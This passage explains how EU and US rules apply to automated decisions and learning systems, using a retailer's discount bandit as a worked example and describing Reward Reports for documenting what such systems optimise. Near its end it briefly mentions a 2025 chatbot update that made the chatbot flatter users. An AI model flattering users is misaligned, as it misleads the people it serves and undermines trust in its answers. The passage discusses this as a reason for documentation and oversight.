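Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a business can make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough, but choosing their next news story normally isn't. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so Article 22 can also apply to businesses that don't deal with the customer directly.

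People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. Online learning makes this information hard to provide, because a newer model may have replaced the one that made the decision. If the service was exploring, an honest explanation would have to include the fact that it chose at random.

From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Consumers will be able to ask how the technology was used and, with some exceptions, opt out. The duties fall on the cloud service's client, and the rules exclude advertising.

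New York has a narrower rule about prices. Since 10 November 2025, businesses that set prices with an algorithm using a customer's personal data have had to display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The rule would not cover purely random price tests like those Instacart described. EU consumer law also requires online sellers to say when an automated decision has personalised a price.

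### A shop that lets a bandit choose discounts

Suppose a large French retailer sells its own goods online in the EU, New York and California. It uses a vendor's contextual bandit to offer each visitor 0%, 10% or 20% off, based on their device and past purchases. The reward is the profit on the sale, and the bandit explores on 10% of visits.

| Rule | Does it apply to the retailer? | Main consequence |
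|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No, even after December 2027 | No assessment of the bandit or its updates |
| AI Act, manipulation bans | Yes, but an ordinary discount is unlikely to cause significant harm | Little change in practice |
| Digital Services Act, recommender rules | No, because the shop sells only its own goods | A marketplace would have to explain its ranking |
| GDPR, general duties | Yes | Inform customers and respect objections to marketing |
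| GDPR, significant automated decisions | Probably not, because the effect is small | No right to human intervention |
| EU rule on personalised prices | Yes | Tell customers before they buy |
| New York's pricing law | Probably, if a discount counts as setting the price | Display the required sentence |
| California's automated decision rules | No, a discount isn't a significant decision | No special notice or opt-out |

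A loyal customer might pay €60 for a coat that somebody else gets for €48, because the bandit has learned that loyal customers buy without a discount. The retailer must tell the loyal customer that it personalised the price. These rules don't require it to reveal the other price, the reward, or the fact that it is experimenting. They also don't require it to keep a holdout group, save a checkpoint or limit exploration.

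The bandit could also learn to give smaller discounts to people of a particular ethnic background, for example because past purchases correlate with ethnicity. EU discrimination law can apply even if nobody intended this. To check for it, the retailer might need data on customers' ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The European Union's 2026 amendment now allows businesses to use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't require them to check for bias.

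The vendor has few duties in this example beyond handling the data securely and as instructed. If it trained one model on several competitors' confidential sales data, antitrust law could also apply, as it did to RealPage.

If the retailer used the bandit to decide who could pay in instalments, it would become the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027 and need a conformity assessment, because evaluating creditworthiness is a high-risk purpose. The amended Act generally requires the original vendor to help by supplying technical documentation and explaining known failures. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Guidance like Microsoft's instruction to clients not to rank loans could therefore protect the vendor and leave the client without the information it needs.

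### Reward Reports

The retailer can comply with all these rules without writing down what its bandit is for. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording this in a Reward Report, a document that describes a learning system and what it optimises. The system's owners update the report for as long as the system runs.

The report has six sections. The first identifies the operator and the dates the reward is in use. The second explains the goal, why the operator chose a learning system over a fixed rule, and which measures it will monitor besides the reward. The third covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision. The fourth and fifth describe the technical design and the tests. The last sets a schedule for reviews, lists events that should trigger an extra one, and logs what changed and why.

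For the discount bandit, the second section would state that the reward is profit per sale, and might add returns, complaints and differences between groups as measures to watch. The vendor and the client would have to write the report together, because each has only part of the information.

For example, Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. They asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. These questions would have been useful to OpenAI before it released the 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users.

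Some existing duties overlap with the proposal. The AI Act will require technical documentation and a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, and large platforms already report on their risks. But none of the laws discussed here requires an ordinary shop or news site to record its system's reward, explain any changes to that reward, or say in advance what would make it switch the system off.

One objection to Reward Reports is that they would add paperwork without enforcement. A client that chose its reward carelessly may do the same with its report, and nobody is required to read it. It makes more sense to log changes that people make, such as a new reward or exploration rate, than to log every automatic update. MSN's service alone could add about 100,000 automatic entries a year, which would make the log useless.

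A companion policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), treats documentation as only a first step. It proposes certification as the long-term goal, with Reward Reports used in the technical assessments that regulators already carry out. It names the US Federal Trade Commission as one possible reader. The Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false statement in a published report could have legal consequences even without a new law.

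The strength of that threat depends on what the company writes. If the retailer promises only to "monitor fairness", an investigator will find it hard to prove that the retailer broke its promise. If it promises to suspend the bandit whenever one group's average discount falls more than two percentage points below another's, an investigator can check the logs to see whether it did.
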